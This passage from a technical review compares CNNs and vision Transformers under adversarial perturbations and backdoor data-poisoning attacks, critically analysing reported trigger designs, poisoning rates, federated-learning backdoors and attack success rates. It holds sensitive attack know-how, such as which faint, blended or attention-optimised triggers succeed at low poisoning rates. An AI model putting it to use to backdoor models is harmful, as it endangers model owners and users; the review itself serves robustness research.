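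The amount of data could explain much of the disagreement. The Transformers did better than the CNNs after long training on 1.3 million images, and worse on a small dataset without pretraining. Pretraining should have reduced that disadvantage in *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, but there the Transformers were compared with a newer CNN than any in EasyRobust's list. The tests also differ. One study's score includes performance on clean and corrupted images, and another study uses a different limit on the perturbation. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so this explanation is a guess.

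### Attacks that transfer from one architecture to another

An attacker who has no access to a model can attack a substitute and hope that the same perturbation fools the target. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) found that perturbations often fail to transfer between a CNN and a ViT. It used larger perturbations than the studies above, about 16 levels on ImageNet and 8 on the CIFAR datasets. With full access to the model, the two strongest attacks reduced accuracy to zero for every model, whether a ViT, an ordinary ResNet or a BiT model (a ResNet with large-scale pretraining like that of the ViTs).

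Transfer was much weaker, especially from BiT to ViT. Perturbations made on a BiT model fooled ViT-L/16 on 5.7% of CIFAR-10, 15.5% of CIFAR-100 and 11.8% of ImageNet pictures. In the other direction, the rates were 42.5%, 47.6% and 34.3%. Benz and colleagues saw the same asymmetry on ImageNet-type pictures. ViT-L/16 misclassified 13.5% to 14.7% of pictures with perturbations made on ResNets, not much more than the 10.7% it got wrong without an attack.

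Shao and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to frequency. A perturbation made on a CNN relies on fine patterns specific to that model, whereas one made on a ViT has to use features other models share. Differences in attention are probably not the whole reason, because transfer can also fail between CNNs. On ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer rates of only 28% and 24.9% between two BiT models, both lower than the rate from ViT-L/16 to the smaller BiT model.

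The same asymmetry appears with universal perturbations, where the attacker adds one fixed pattern to every picture. With full access to the model and a limit of ten levels of change per pixel value, Benz and colleagues fooled ViTs and CNNs at similar rates, between 85% and 94%. Patterns made on CNNs raised the ViTs' error rates only to between 11.6% and 13.5%. MLP-Mixer, which mixes information across the whole picture with fixed weights, misclassified more than 95% of pictures whichever model the pattern came from. Its global mixing did not suppress a fixed pattern spread over the whole picture, and Benz and colleagues have no clear explanation for its high error rate.

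Mahmood and colleagues tried to use low transfer as a defence by combining a ViT with a BiT model. The combination was very robust against attackers who could only query it or train substitutes. An attacker with full access could defeat it by blending the gradients of both models and using the ViT's attention weights to guide the perturbation.

Later work suggests that the difference between architectures is less dependable. Mondal and Jagtap describe perturbations that fool both ViTs and CNNs, but only after someone rescales or compresses the image or changes its brightness curve. In 2026 experiments by Wei and colleagues, the ViT had no clear advantage as a target even under ordinary transfer. They made perturbations on adversarially trained ResNet-18 models and applied them to adversarially trained DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 models. Of the images each model normally got right, DenseNet-121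 still classified 90.6% to 94.7% correctly and ViT-B/16 90.2% to 93.1%.

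## Backdoor experiments that compare architectures

Most backdoor attacks work because the model adapts to the trigger during training. Three studies compare CNNs and ViTs under such attacks in some detail, but they differ greatly in how much they let the model adapt. Subramanya and colleagues trained only the last layer of each network. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, took pretrained networks and fine-tuned them (continued their training) on smaller datasets. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *You Are Catching My Attention*, also fine-tuned pretrained networks, but for a single pass over ImageNet.

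| Study | Pictures | What training could change | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanya and colleagues | ImageNet | Last layer only, ten passes | 0.05% |
| Doan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, traffic signs, TinyImageNet | The network, by fine-tuning | Under 10% |
| Yuan and colleagues | ImageNet | The network, one pass | 10% |

These differences probably account for much of the disagreement between the three studies.

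### Training only the last layer

Subramanya and colleagues started with seven networks already trained on clean pictures. For each experiment, they chose a source class and a target class, such as "mountain bike" and "iPod", and added 600 poisoned pictures to ImageNet. The trigger only had to make the network classify pictures of the source class as the target class. ImageNet has about 1,300 training pictures per class, so nearly a third of the pictures labelled as the target class were poisoned, even though the overall poisoning rate was tiny. They then froze the backbone, meaning every layer except the last, and trained the last layer to recognise all 1,000 classes. They repeated this for ten pairs of classes.

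They used three attacks: BadNets with a visible patch, the warping attack WaNet, and a hidden-trigger attack that faintly changes correctly labelled pictures so that their internal features resemble those of a source picture with the patch on it. The table gives the ASR for each.

| Model | How it combines information | BadNets | Hidden trigger | WaNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Convolution, no skip connections | 63.0% | 55.0% | 12.8% | 43.6% |
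| ResNet18 | Convolution | 56.2% | 41.8% | 26.0% | 41.3% |
| ResNet50 | Convolution | 52.4% | 34.8% | 32.2% | 39.8% |
| PatchConv | Convolution, then one attention block | 46.2% | 38.4% | 35.4% | 40.0% |
| ViT-Base | Global attention | 69.6% | 61.4% | 41.8% | 57.6% |
| CaiT | Global attention | 68.7% | 81.6% | 29.3% | 59.9% |
| ResMLP | Fixed-weight mixing | 27.0% | 23.2% | 27.8% | 26.0% |

The abstract calls ViT the least robust architecture, but CaiT, a deeper relative of ViT, has a slightly higher average ASR. ResMLP's ranking as the most robust also depends on the patch triggers, since VGG16 and ResNet18 both had a lower ASR than ResMLP under the warping attack.

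ASR varies a lot between the class pairs behind these averages. Subramanya and colleagues report the hidden-trigger results for every pair, and ResNet50's ASR ranges from 6% to 60%. Each figure is rough because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class. Still, ViT-Base had a higher ASR than ResNet50 in nine of the ten pairs and tied with it in the tenth, so the difference between these two models is unlikely to be due to the choice of classes.

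Because the backbone is frozen, the attention layers never train on poisoned images and can't learn to select the trigger the way they do in Wang and Arora's theorem. The last layer can use the trigger only if it still shows in the final features of a network never trained to detect it. This makes the experiment a better test of the literal suppression claim than most backdoor studies. A local patch left a more usable trace in the features of ViT-Base than in those of ResNet50, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

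Subramanya and colleagues tried to measure that trace directly. They pasted a patch on half of ImageNet's images and trained a linear classifier to tell which images had one. The classifier did best with ViT features, but its ranking of the other architectures did not always match their ranking by attack success rate (ASR). The researchers do not regard the test as conclusive.

Because the backbone is frozen, its features come entirely from pretraining, so the comparison is also very sensitive to how each model was pretrained. Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that the seven models were not all pretrained in the same way. As we saw, training with CutMix can remove a Transformer's advantage against texture patches, and a similar difference in augmentation could affect how strongly a pasted trigger shows in the features. The models also differ in size. ViT-Small is much closer in size to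 ResNet50 than ViT-Base is, and its average ASR was 50.9%. Comparing ResNet50 with ViT-Small instead of ViT-Base reduces the gap from 18 percentage points to 11.

### Replacing attention with fixed weights

ResMLP and ViT differ in more than attention, so ResMLP's low ASR doesn't show that attention makes ViT more vulnerable. Subramanya and colleagues therefore replaced the self-attention layers in ViT-Small with the fixed-weight layers of ResMLP and kept the normalisation, class token and position vectors. They trained the standard and altered versions from scratch on ImageNet and ran the same three attacks on the last layer.

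| | ViT-Small | ViT-Small with fixed-weight mixing | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets ASR | 69.0% | 54.4% | 52.4% |
| Hidden-trigger ASR | 56.2% | 37.4% | 34.8% |
| WaNet ASR | 27.4% | 20.4% | 32.2% |
| Average ASR | 50.9% | 37.4% | 39.8% |
| Accuracy before the attack | 78.2% | 72.7% | 73.9% |

Both versions of ViT-Small have global reach, but only the standard one has input-dependent weights. The version with fixed weights was about as vulnerable to the two patch attacks as ResNet50, and the standard version was clearly more vulnerable. If global reach suppressed local triggers, both should have been less vulnerable than ResNet50. In this experiment, global reach by itself had little effect on vulnerability to local triggers, and the added vulnerability came with the input-dependent weights. Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern with adversarial patches.

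Subramanya and colleagues suspect that attention lets a few trigger tokens dominate. This is plausible for a patch, but it can't explain why replacing attention also reduced the ASR of the warping attack by about a quarter, since a warp has no small group of tokens that could dominate. That reduction was slightly larger in relative terms than the one for BadNets. Subramanya and colleagues also suggest, more generally, that Transformer blocks preserve simple features of the picture deep into the network, which would explain the results for both kinds of trigger.

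The loss of 5.5 points of clean accuracy also complicates the interpretation, because a weaker network may have poorer features in general, including poorer traces of a trigger. However, low accuracy alone does not guarantee a low ASR, since ResNet18 was the least accurate of the seven models and slightly more vulnerable on average than ResNet50. The altered ViT-Small was still 11 points more vulnerable than ResMLP, so attention accounts for only part of the difference between ViT and ResMLP.

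### When the rest of the network can learn the trigger

ResMLP lost much of its robustness when all its layers were trained on poisoned images. Subramanya and colleagues trained ViT-Small and ResMLP from scratch on ImageNet poisoned with BadNets, for 50 epochs and using five pairs of classes. The attack success rate was 98.4% for ViT-Small and 89.2% for ResMLP, compared with 69.0% and 27.0% when the backbones were frozen. Training on poisoned images can adjust ResMLP's mixing weights so that they carry the trigger to the output.

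Doan and colleagues found little difference between architectures when they fine-tuned pretrained models. They used CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes), and TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes). All their models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet. This removes one of the main differences between the models that Subramanya and colleagues compared. The table gives the ASR for a BadNets patch.

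| Dataset | ViT | DeiT | VGG11 | ResNet18 | BiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5% | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| GTSRB | 96.5% | 95.6% | 91.2% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 98.0% | 95.8% | 88.6% | 96.2% | 96.9% |

Doan and colleagues conclude that ViTs are at least as vulnerable as CNNs, and that patch attacks seem slightly more successful on them. The evidence for the second claim is weak. ViT was ahead of BiT, the large pretrained ResNet, by less than 2 points on every dataset, and DeiT was behind both ResNet18 and BiT on TinyImageNet. All these figures are also close to the maximum, so they would hardly show a difference in how easily two networks learn a trigger. But the results are strong evidence that a ViT can learn a small trigger. Doan and colleagues also report similar results for a single-pixel trigger.

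Architectures can differ more when the attack makes the trigger harder to learn. *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies visual state space models, but it also trains ResNet18 and DeiT-tiny from scratch on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. With an ordinary BadNets patch, the ASR was above 99% for both models on both datasets. The paper also tests TaCT and Adaptive-Patch, in which some training images show the trigger but keep their correct label, so the model has to learn a more complicated rule than "trigger means target class".

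| Attack and dataset | ResNet18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|
| TaCT, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 24.4% |
| TaCT, GTSRB | 99.8% | 10.4% |
| Adaptive-Patch, CIFAR-10 | 99.1% | 74.6% |
| Adaptive-Patch, GTSRB | 42.0% | 2.1% |

These results favour the suppression claim more than the other backdoor comparisons discussed here, because the triggers are local and the Transformer learned them much less well. But they don't show that attention weakened the triggers. DeiT-tiny detected the same general kind of pattern almost perfectly in the BadNets test, so it may have struggled with the more complicated rule. It was also 3 to 4 points less accurate on clean pictures, as expected of a small Transformer trained on a small dataset without pretraining.

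The ranking reversed on ImageNet, where Lee and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with 2% of the images poisoned. A BadNets patch had an ASR of 95.5% on DeiT-tiny and 75.9% on ResNet18, but only 35.3% on MambaOut, a newer convolutional design in which some values act as gates for others. The gap between the two convolutional models is about twice the gap between DeiT-tiny and ResNet18, so the comparison depends heavily on which CNN represents the family.

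### Local triggers and faint global ones

Yuan and colleagues compared local and global triggers within one experiment. They used the official pretrained DeiTs and ResNets and poisoned 10% of ImageNet. The local trigger was a white square near the top left corner. The global one was a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image. With a blend ratio $\alpha$, a picture $x$ and a trigger picture $t$, the poisoned picture is

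$$\hat{x} = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,t$$

At $\alpha = 0.02$, no pixel value changes by more than about 5 of the 255 brightness steps. Yuan and colleagues trained with ratios of 0.02 and 0.04 but tested with 0.2, so the trigger was five or ten times as strong in testing as in training.

| Trigger in training | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel square, aligned with the patch grid | 91.5% | 94.1% | 96.3% | 96.3% |
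| 32-pixel square, aligned | 93.5% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| 16-pixel square, shifted by half a patch | 92.4% | 94.6% | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Blended, ratio 0.02 | 94.8% | 94.7% | 21.2% | 21.6% |
| Blended, ratio 0.04 | 99.2% | 99.9% | 91.5% | 94.8% |

The large difference is in the fourth row, where the faintest blended trigger mostly failed on the DeiTs but worked almost every time on the ResNets. The Transformers therefore resisted the global pattern. As with whole-image perturbations, dilution cannot explain this, because the trigger covers the whole image.

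The resistance also held only over a narrow range of blend ratios. Doubling the ratio in training raised the attack's success rate on DeiT-S from 21.6% to 94.8%. The ResNets were more sensitive to the trigger, but they also lost more accuracy on clean pictures. With the faintest trigger, ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2% and ResNet-18's from 69.1% to 58.7%, while DeiT-S lost less than a point. One possible reason is that the ResNets began responding to some clean pictures as if the trigger were present, but Yuan and colleagues don't report which errors the networks made. An owner who checked accuracy would be much more likely to notice a problem with those ResNets than with the DeiTs.

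The fourth row is harder to interpret because the trigger was ten times as strong in testing as in training. The DeiTs may never have learned the faint trigger, or they may have learned it but not recognised the stronger version. In tests on CNNs, *BackdoorBench* (2024) found that a stronger blended trigger at test time usually makes the attack more successful, once the strength passes a threshold. If that also holds for Transformers, the first explanation is more likely. Testing the DeiTs at a ratio of 0.02 would help distinguish the two explanations.

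Fine-tuning lasted only one pass, with the same small learning rate for every model, so the experiment measures how quickly a network learns a trigger more than whether it can. Even at the same learning rate, a DeiT and a ResNet may change at different speeds. With longer or different training, Transformers do learn blended triggers. Lee and colleagues measured an ASR of 92.2% for DeiT-tiny and 98.6% for ResNet18 with a Hello Kitty trigger on ImageNet, and when they trained the models from scratch, DeiT-tiny was slightly ahead of ResNet18. Subramanya and colleagues reached 86.0% on ViT-Base with a similar pattern, even though they trained only the last layer, and 62.0% on ResMLP. None of these experiments isolates the effect of training time, because the blend ratios and models may also differ.

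Pretraining can reverse which kind of trigger works better. *BadRes* (2022) includes tests on BEiT, a ViT pretrained by hiding patches and predicting what was in them. A pasted trigger worked less well on BEiT, and a blended one reached 90.75%. The paper's explanation is that a network trained to cope with missing patches is less affected when a trigger covers one, whereas a blended trigger affects every patch.

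### Whether the trigger fits the patch grid

Yuan and colleagues conclude that ViTs are more sensitive than CNNs to triggers that fill a whole patch. The difference in their data is small, about 2 points between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 for the 16-pixel square, and it depends on alignment. Shifting the square by half a patch in each direction lowered the ASR by 5 points for DeiT-T and 2 for DeiT-S, and raised it slightly for both ResNets. Each DeiT then had a lower ASR than the ResNet of similar size. Because the gaps are small and the comparison had no repeated runs, the safest reading is that both architectures learn a white square almost equally well.

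Yuan and colleagues' attention maps of DeiT-T show a large increase in attention at an aligned square, but not at a misaligned one or under a blended trigger. They think this is why aligned triggers work better. But the misaligned square still succeeded on 91.1% of pictures with the same model. A trigger evidently doesn't need to capture much attention to work, so low attention to a pattern is poor evidence that the network has suppressed it.

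The patch grid may matter more for where a trigger works after training. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a ViT with a trigger in the central patch and tested the trigger in each of the 196 patches. The average ASR over all positions was 99.3% when the trigger replaced the patch's pixels and 79.8% when it was added faintly to them. A small CNN trained on CIFAR-10 responded only at the exact position used in training. Its average ASR was about 10%, which may mean, on a dataset with ten classes, that the trigger had no effect anywhere else. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to self-attention. If they are right, global attention makes a local pattern effective in more places, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it suppresses local perturbations.

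The models and datasets in this test are badly matched, although Liu and colleagues say that more advanced CNNs on a larger dataset also showed only a very limited effect. A more serious problem is that some of their other results are inconsistent with this test. A patch-sized BadNets trigger on ViT-Base had an ASR of 99.9% at its trained position on ImageNet, but an average of only 1.2% over all positions. A faint trigger trained in the top left corner worked well only along its own row and column. CNNs can also respond to a trigger away from its trained position. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *BackdoorBench*, a trigger trained in the top left corner could also work in the top right, though not in either bottom corner, and this effect disappeared on CIFAR-100. So a ViT can generalise a trigger across the whole image, but this depends on the trigger and its position during training.

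### A trigger optimised to attract attention

Yuan and colleagues also poisoned the training data with a trigger that, unlike the white square, was optimised so that its patch received as much attention as possible in every layer. After one training pass, this trigger produced the target class on 100% of pictures for three sizes of DeiT and three sizes of LeViT, the hybrid of convolution and attention. Before the poisoned training, it had done so in at most 0.02% of cases, so attracting attention was not enough by itself to produce the target class.

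The advantage over the white square was greatest when there was little poison. The table gives the ASR for DeiT-T.

| Poisoning rate | White square | Attention-optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.3% | 100% |
| 2% | 94.2% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 100% |
| 0.2% | 0.02% | 95.3% |

Both triggers cover the same single patch. A 4 by 4 pixel version of the optimised trigger, a sixteenth of that area, still reached 99.87% at a poisoning rate of 10%. A trigger's area is therefore a poor predictor of whether a ViT will learn it. This agrees with the attention formula and with the test-time attacks that targeted the attention weights.

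Yuan and colleagues did not give the ResNets an equally well-optimised trigger, so the experiment can't be used to rank the architectures. A trigger tuned to a CNN's features might also need very little poisoned data. *IU* (2026) tested a similar case with triggers generated using a pretrained CNN. These transferred well to other CNNs but only partly to a ViT, where the ASR was 5.1% at a poisoning rate of 0.16% and 75.4% at 0.62%. Both the attention-optimised trigger and these CNN-based ones worked well on the type of model they were designed for.

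The white-square attack collapsed when the poisoning rate fell from 2% to 1%, which could suggest that a ViT needs a minimum amount of poison to learn a simple local trigger. Similarly, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that its standard poisoning rate of 1% did not produce a working BadNets backdoor in two small pretrained ViTs, and it uses 10% instead. But the architecture alone doesn't determine the threshold. Liu and colleagues report a 1% poisoning rate and 20 training passes for ImageNet, and a patch-sized BadNets trigger reached 99.9% on ViT-Base, a larger model. Yuan and colleagues trained for one pass and did not report the same curve for a ResNet, so we can't tell whether a CNN would have needed less poison under the same conditions.

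### The clash over warping triggers

The studies disagree most about WaNet.

| Study and training | Transformers | CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Subramanya and colleagues, last layer only | 27.4–41.8% | 12.8–32.2% |
| Doan and colleagues, fine-tuning on three datasets | 98.3–99.99% | 99.2–99.99% |
| Liu and colleagues, fine-tuning on four datasets | 92.4–99.8% | Not tested |
| Lee and colleagues, from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 27.4% | 94.5% |
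| Lee and colleagues, from scratch on GTSRB | 14.4% | 74.1% |

Transformers appeared to strongly resist warping when trained from scratch, but they learned it almost perfectly when fine-tuned. With frozen backbones, the ranking depends on the size of the ViT, since ViT-Base had a higher ASR than ResNet50 and ViT-Small had a lower one. PatchConv (not in the table), which is mostly convolutional but ends in an attention block, had an ASR of 35.4%, between those of the two ViTs.

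Whether the backbone was frozen and how it was pretrained seem to explain this better than architecture does. A frozen backbone cannot become sensitive to a slight warp, and its earlier training may have made it insensitive to small distortions of shape. The low ASR of every model in the first row fits this explanation. Fine-tuning allows the backbone to become sensitive to the warp, and large-scale pretraining gives a ViT useful features to start from. A small Transformer trained from scratch on small images starts without such features. Nguyen and Tran found that networks often detect a warp through its pixel-level artefacts, and a CNN may detect these more easily because its filters compare neighbouring pixels from the first layer on. This last step is a guess, because nobody has trained the same ViT on the same warped images both with and without pretraining.

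Another result from Lee and colleagues suggests that DeiT-tiny's failures to learn triggers are not a fixed limit of its architecture. ISSBA, an attack that adds a faint pattern made separately for each picture, had an ASR of 1.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.95% on GTSRB against DeiT-tiny, which was trained from scratch both times. Against ResNet18, its ASR was above 99.9% on both datasets.

Results for warping triggers are also relevant to the idea that skip connections help patterns survive in CNNs. *BackdoorBench* found that VGG19, which has no skip connections, generally learned warping and other picture-specific triggers less well than a ResNet and a ConvNeXt did, and it suggests that skip connections may amplify backdoor signals. In the experiments of Subramanya and colleagues, VGG16 likewise had the lowest ASR under WaNet. Local triggers, however, often worked better on VGG networks. BadNets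 worked especially well on VGG19 in *BackdoorBench*, and VGG16 was the most vulnerable of the three standard CNNs to both patch attacks in the frozen-backbone tests. But VGG11 had the lowest patch ASR on all three datasets of Doan and colleagues. Skip connections may therefore help a network learn a subtle global trigger, but these results do not show that a patch trigger needs them.

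## Recent reports of weaker backdoors in Transformers

The strongest recent evidence that Transformers resist backdoors comes from federated-learning experiments that Wang and colleagues published in March 2026. Their ViT needed more than twice as much poison as their ResNet to reach the same attack success rate. A few other papers from the past year report related results, mostly as side findings. The differences between the models are real, but attention is rarely the best explanation for them.

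### Backdoors in federated learning

Federated learning proceeds in rounds. In each one, a server sends the shared model to participants, called clients, and adds a weighted sum of the weight changes they return:

$$w^{(t+1)} = w^{(t)} + \sum_{i\in S_t}\gamma_i\,\Delta w_i^{(t)}$$

Here $w^{(t)}$ is the model's weights after $t$ rounds, $S_t$ is the set of participating clients, $\Delta w_i^{(t)}$ is the update client $i$ sends, and $\gamma_i$ is that client's share in the sum. Because the server has no access to the training images, a malicious client can poison its own and send an update that carries part of a backdoor.

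The server averages that update with updates from honest clients, whose training doesn't reinforce the backdoor. Either this averaging or what happens to the trigger inside the network could therefore weaken the backdoor, and a low ASR alone doesn't show which did.

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 clients and randomly selected ten to train in each round. They divided half of CIFAR-10 among the clients, giving each about 250 training images on average, and varied the mix of classes between clients, as would happen in practice. Each selected client made five passes over its images. The models were ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 (a CNN in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers), VGG-16 (a plain stack of convolutions) and ViT-Base. A second set of experiments used 100 ImageNet classes and replaced ResNet-18 with ResNet-50.

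The trigger was a fractal pattern, whose structure repeats at several scales. The attack added it to the image's frequency components. Because the conversion between pixels and frequencies is linear, this had the same effect as adding a filtered version of the pattern to the whole image.

### Two scores for sensitivity to a trigger

To explain differences between architectures, Wang and colleagues define two scores. The first, Structural Response Sensitivity (SRS), is the weighted sum of layer responses $R_l$ from the start of this report. The second, the Structural Compatibility Coefficient (SCC), compares a network's SRS for the fractal trigger with its SRS for a conventional, fixed trigger:

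$$\mathrm{SRS}(f,\delta)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l R_l(\delta), \qquad \mathrm{SCC}(f)=\frac{\mathrm{SRS}(f,\delta_{\mathrm{fractal}})}{\mathrm{SRS}(f,\delta_{\mathrm{static}})}$$

An SCC above 1 means that the network responds more strongly to the fractal trigger than to the conventional one.

A low SCC is weak evidence of suppression because SCC is a ratio. Suppose network A's responses to the fractal and fixed triggers are 2 and 1, and network B's are 4 and 8. Network B is more sensitive to both triggers, but its SCC is 0.5 and network A's is 2. A ViT could therefore have a low SCC because it responds very strongly to fixed patches, which is the opposite of suppression. Separate SRS values for each trigger would show whether this is the case, but Wang and colleagues report only the ratio for each architecture.

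The attack also estimates SRS in a way that departs from the definition. For $m$ test pictures $x_j$, it computes

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SRS}}(f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl(\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(f(x_j+\delta_{\mathrm{fractal}}))\rVert-\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(f(x_j))\rVert\Bigr)$$

This is the average increase in the length of the loss gradient when the picture carries the trigger. The gradient is taken with respect to the network's weights $\theta$, so the estimate measures how much more a triggered picture would change the weights in training. That may well help predict how fast a network learns the trigger. It is little help in judging whether the pattern weakens as it passes through the layers, and neither the layers nor their weights $\alpha_l$ appear in it.

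### More poison for the same success rate

With a poisoning ratio of 10% on CIFAR-10, the attack reached an ASR of 76.0% on ViT-Base, well below its ASR on ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. Wang and colleagues also raised the ratio until the ASR settled at 85%. This took a ratio of 5% for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 and about 12% for ViT-Base. The ordering was the same on the larger ImageNet images, so the result does not depend on CIFAR-10's small image size.

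This measures resistance better than comparing ASRs that are all near 100%. If the result holds up, an attacker has to corrupt about 2.4 times as much to backdoor a ViT, though Wang and colleagues don't say whether their ratio counts clients or pictures. The ViT also kept high accuracy on clean pictures, so it had not just failed to learn.

The advantage is small compared with what a server can achieve by other means. At a poisoning ratio of 5%, when Wang and colleagues added noise to limit the influence of individual clients, the ASR on ResNet-18 fell from 89.2% to 58.7% with medium noise and to 37.8% with the highest noise level.

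They also report a correlation of 0.91 between SCC and ASR across architectures on CIFAR-10. They list only four models for that dataset, although the text also mentions "shallow CNNs". With four points, two unrelated, normally distributed quantities would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 9% of the time. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 are also high on both measures, while VGG-16 and ViT-Base are low on both, so almost any property that separates these two pairs would correlate strongly with ASR.

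### Whether attention caused the difference

The trigger covers the whole picture, so these experiments do not test a local perturbation, and dilution cannot explain the ViT's result. Wang and colleagues replaced the fractal pattern with a fixed trigger in one experiment, but only on ResNet-18, where the change lowered the ASR from 89.2% to 72.5%. The same replacement on ViT-Base would have been much more informative about the claim.

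The attack was also markedly less successful on VGG-16, which is a bigger problem for an explanation based on attention because VGG-16 has none. Wang and colleagues attribute this to VGG-16's lack of skip connections, but ViTs have skip connections, so that can't explain the ViT's result. They also suggest that architectures with "highly dispersed representations" weaken the trigger, which may be meant to cover the ViT. The account then relies on one reason for VGG-16 and another for ViT-Base, each supported by a single model.

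Training could also explain the weaker backdoors. Wang and colleagues trained all models using stochastic gradient descent with the same settings and an initial learning rate of 0.1, a typical recipe for a CNN. A shared recipe can favour the architecture it suits, as Bai and colleagues found in adversarial training. Wang and colleagues don't say whether any model was pretrained. ViT-Base would normally struggle to reach high accuracy from scratch on 25,000 small images, so I would guess theirs was pretrained. A pretrained ViT that changes slowly under an unsuitable optimiser would keep its clean accuracy and learn the trigger poorly, which matches their results.

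The correlation between SCC and ASR may be partly built into the attack, because clients with a higher SCC embed a stronger trigger. For example, if the strength grows with the square root of SCC, a model with half the score receives a trigger 71% as strong. Another rule works in the opposite direction and can as much as double the strength where SRS is low. Wang and colleagues do not report the resulting strengths for each architecture, so ViT-Base may have faced a weaker trigger than ResNet-18. They argue that fixing the poisoning ratio rules out differences in attack intensity, but the trigger strength can still vary when the amount of poison is fixed.

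Even without this problem, the score and the success rate both measure how a network reacts to the same trigger, so their agreement is not surprising and doesn't identify which part of the architecture is responsible.

The paper's conclusion also raises some doubt about what the paper tested. It describes a different method, FDBA, which builds triggers from image edges and colour-channel noise, and reports an ASR of 94.5% on CIFAR-10 with less than 5% poisoning. None of this matches the experiments in the body of the paper, and it looks like text left over from another manuscript. The mismatch does not show that the ViT figures are wrong, but I would want to see them replicated before relying on them.

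### Small triggers in street scenes

*Poisoning the Pixels* comes closer to testing the claim because its triggers are small. The attacks make a segmentation model mislabel parts of street scenes, such as by labelling a car as road. The trigger for attacks on objects is one translucent circle or triangle about an eighth as wide as the object. The attack on background regions uses ten much smaller triangles. ASR here is the share of attacked pixels that receive the attacker's label.

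The table compares three models with convolutional backbones (ConvNeXt-T, PSPNet and DeepLabV3) and three with Transformer backbones.

| Attack | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 | ViT-B | DeiT-S | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car labelled as person | 93.5% | 90.9% | 93.7% | 91.9% | 91.5% | 93.8% |
| Car labelled as road | 94.3% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 92.5% | 90.4% | 94.9% |
| Road labelled as car | 98.4% | 97.8% | 95.9% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 98.2% |
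| Pavement labelled as road | 93.2% | 93.2% | 90.5% | 91.9% | 90.2% | 93.3% |

The paper attributes the slightly lower figures for ViT-B and DeiT-S to global token interactions. Swin-T, whose attention is mostly local, fits this explanation because it was about as vulnerable as ConvNeXt-T. These four models use the same type of output module, so they are easier to compare with each other than with PSPNet and DeepLabV3.

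But the pattern depends on the choice of CNN. ViT-B was more vulnerable than DeepLabV3 to three of the four attacks, and more vulnerable than PSPNet to one. ViT-B's ASR was also only 1.2 to 1.8 points below ConvNeXt-T's. By comparison, when only the trigger size changed, ConvNeXt-T's ASR in the first attack varied between 91.5% and 94.5%, with no steady trend.

Several other differences could produce gaps of this size. ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T both build features at several scales, which helps with labelling individual pixels, while ViT-B and DeiT-S use a single grid of patches. ConvNeXt-T was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet than the backbones of PSPNet and DeepLabV3, and the paper does not report how the Transformers were pretrained. The shape, size and strength of the triggers were also chosen using CNNs, then reused on the Transformers. Model size is less likely to explain ViT-B's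 lower figures, because ViT-B is about three times as large as ConvNeXt-T.

The high poisoning rate makes a difference between the architectures harder to detect. The ConvNeXt-T figures in the table are for a rate of 20%. At 5%, ConvNeXt-T's ASR was still between 87.9% and 93.5%, but there are no matching figures for the Transformers. If global attention makes small triggers harder to learn, the effect should be easiest to detect when few training examples contain them.

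Trigger position would also be worth testing on a ViT, since the paper varied it only on ConvNeXt-T. When the trigger lay outside the car instead of at its centre, ConvNeXt-T labelled 70.1% of the car's pixels as road, down from 94.3%. A ViT can pass information between distant patches in one layer, so moving the trigger might weaken the attack less. In that case, global attention would help the attacker.

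### Triggers designed on a CNN

The universal backdoor in *IU* gives larger differences. It plants 1,000 triggers at once, one for each ImageNet class. Each trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, produced by a generator network trained to fool a pretrained ResNet-18. The poisoning rates in the table correspond to two, five and eight pictures per trigger.

| Poisoning rate | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ViT |
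|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 72.0% | 79.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.39% | 85.8% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| 0.62% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 75.4% |

The ViT needed about four times as much poisoned data as ResNet-18 to reach a similar ASR (75.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.62%, against 72.0% at 0.16%). This advantage is larger than in the federated experiments, but dilution of a local pattern can't explain it because the trigger again covers the whole image.

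*IU* attributes the weaker backdoor to the transfer from a CNN to a ViT, whose internal features differ. The ViT's quality may also have contributed. It classified only about 61% of clean images correctly, compared with about 70% for ResNet-18 and 75% for ResNet-50, and the paper's only ImageNet training recipe is a standard one for CNNs. The paper doesn't give the ViT's size, so we can't rule out model size as another cause.

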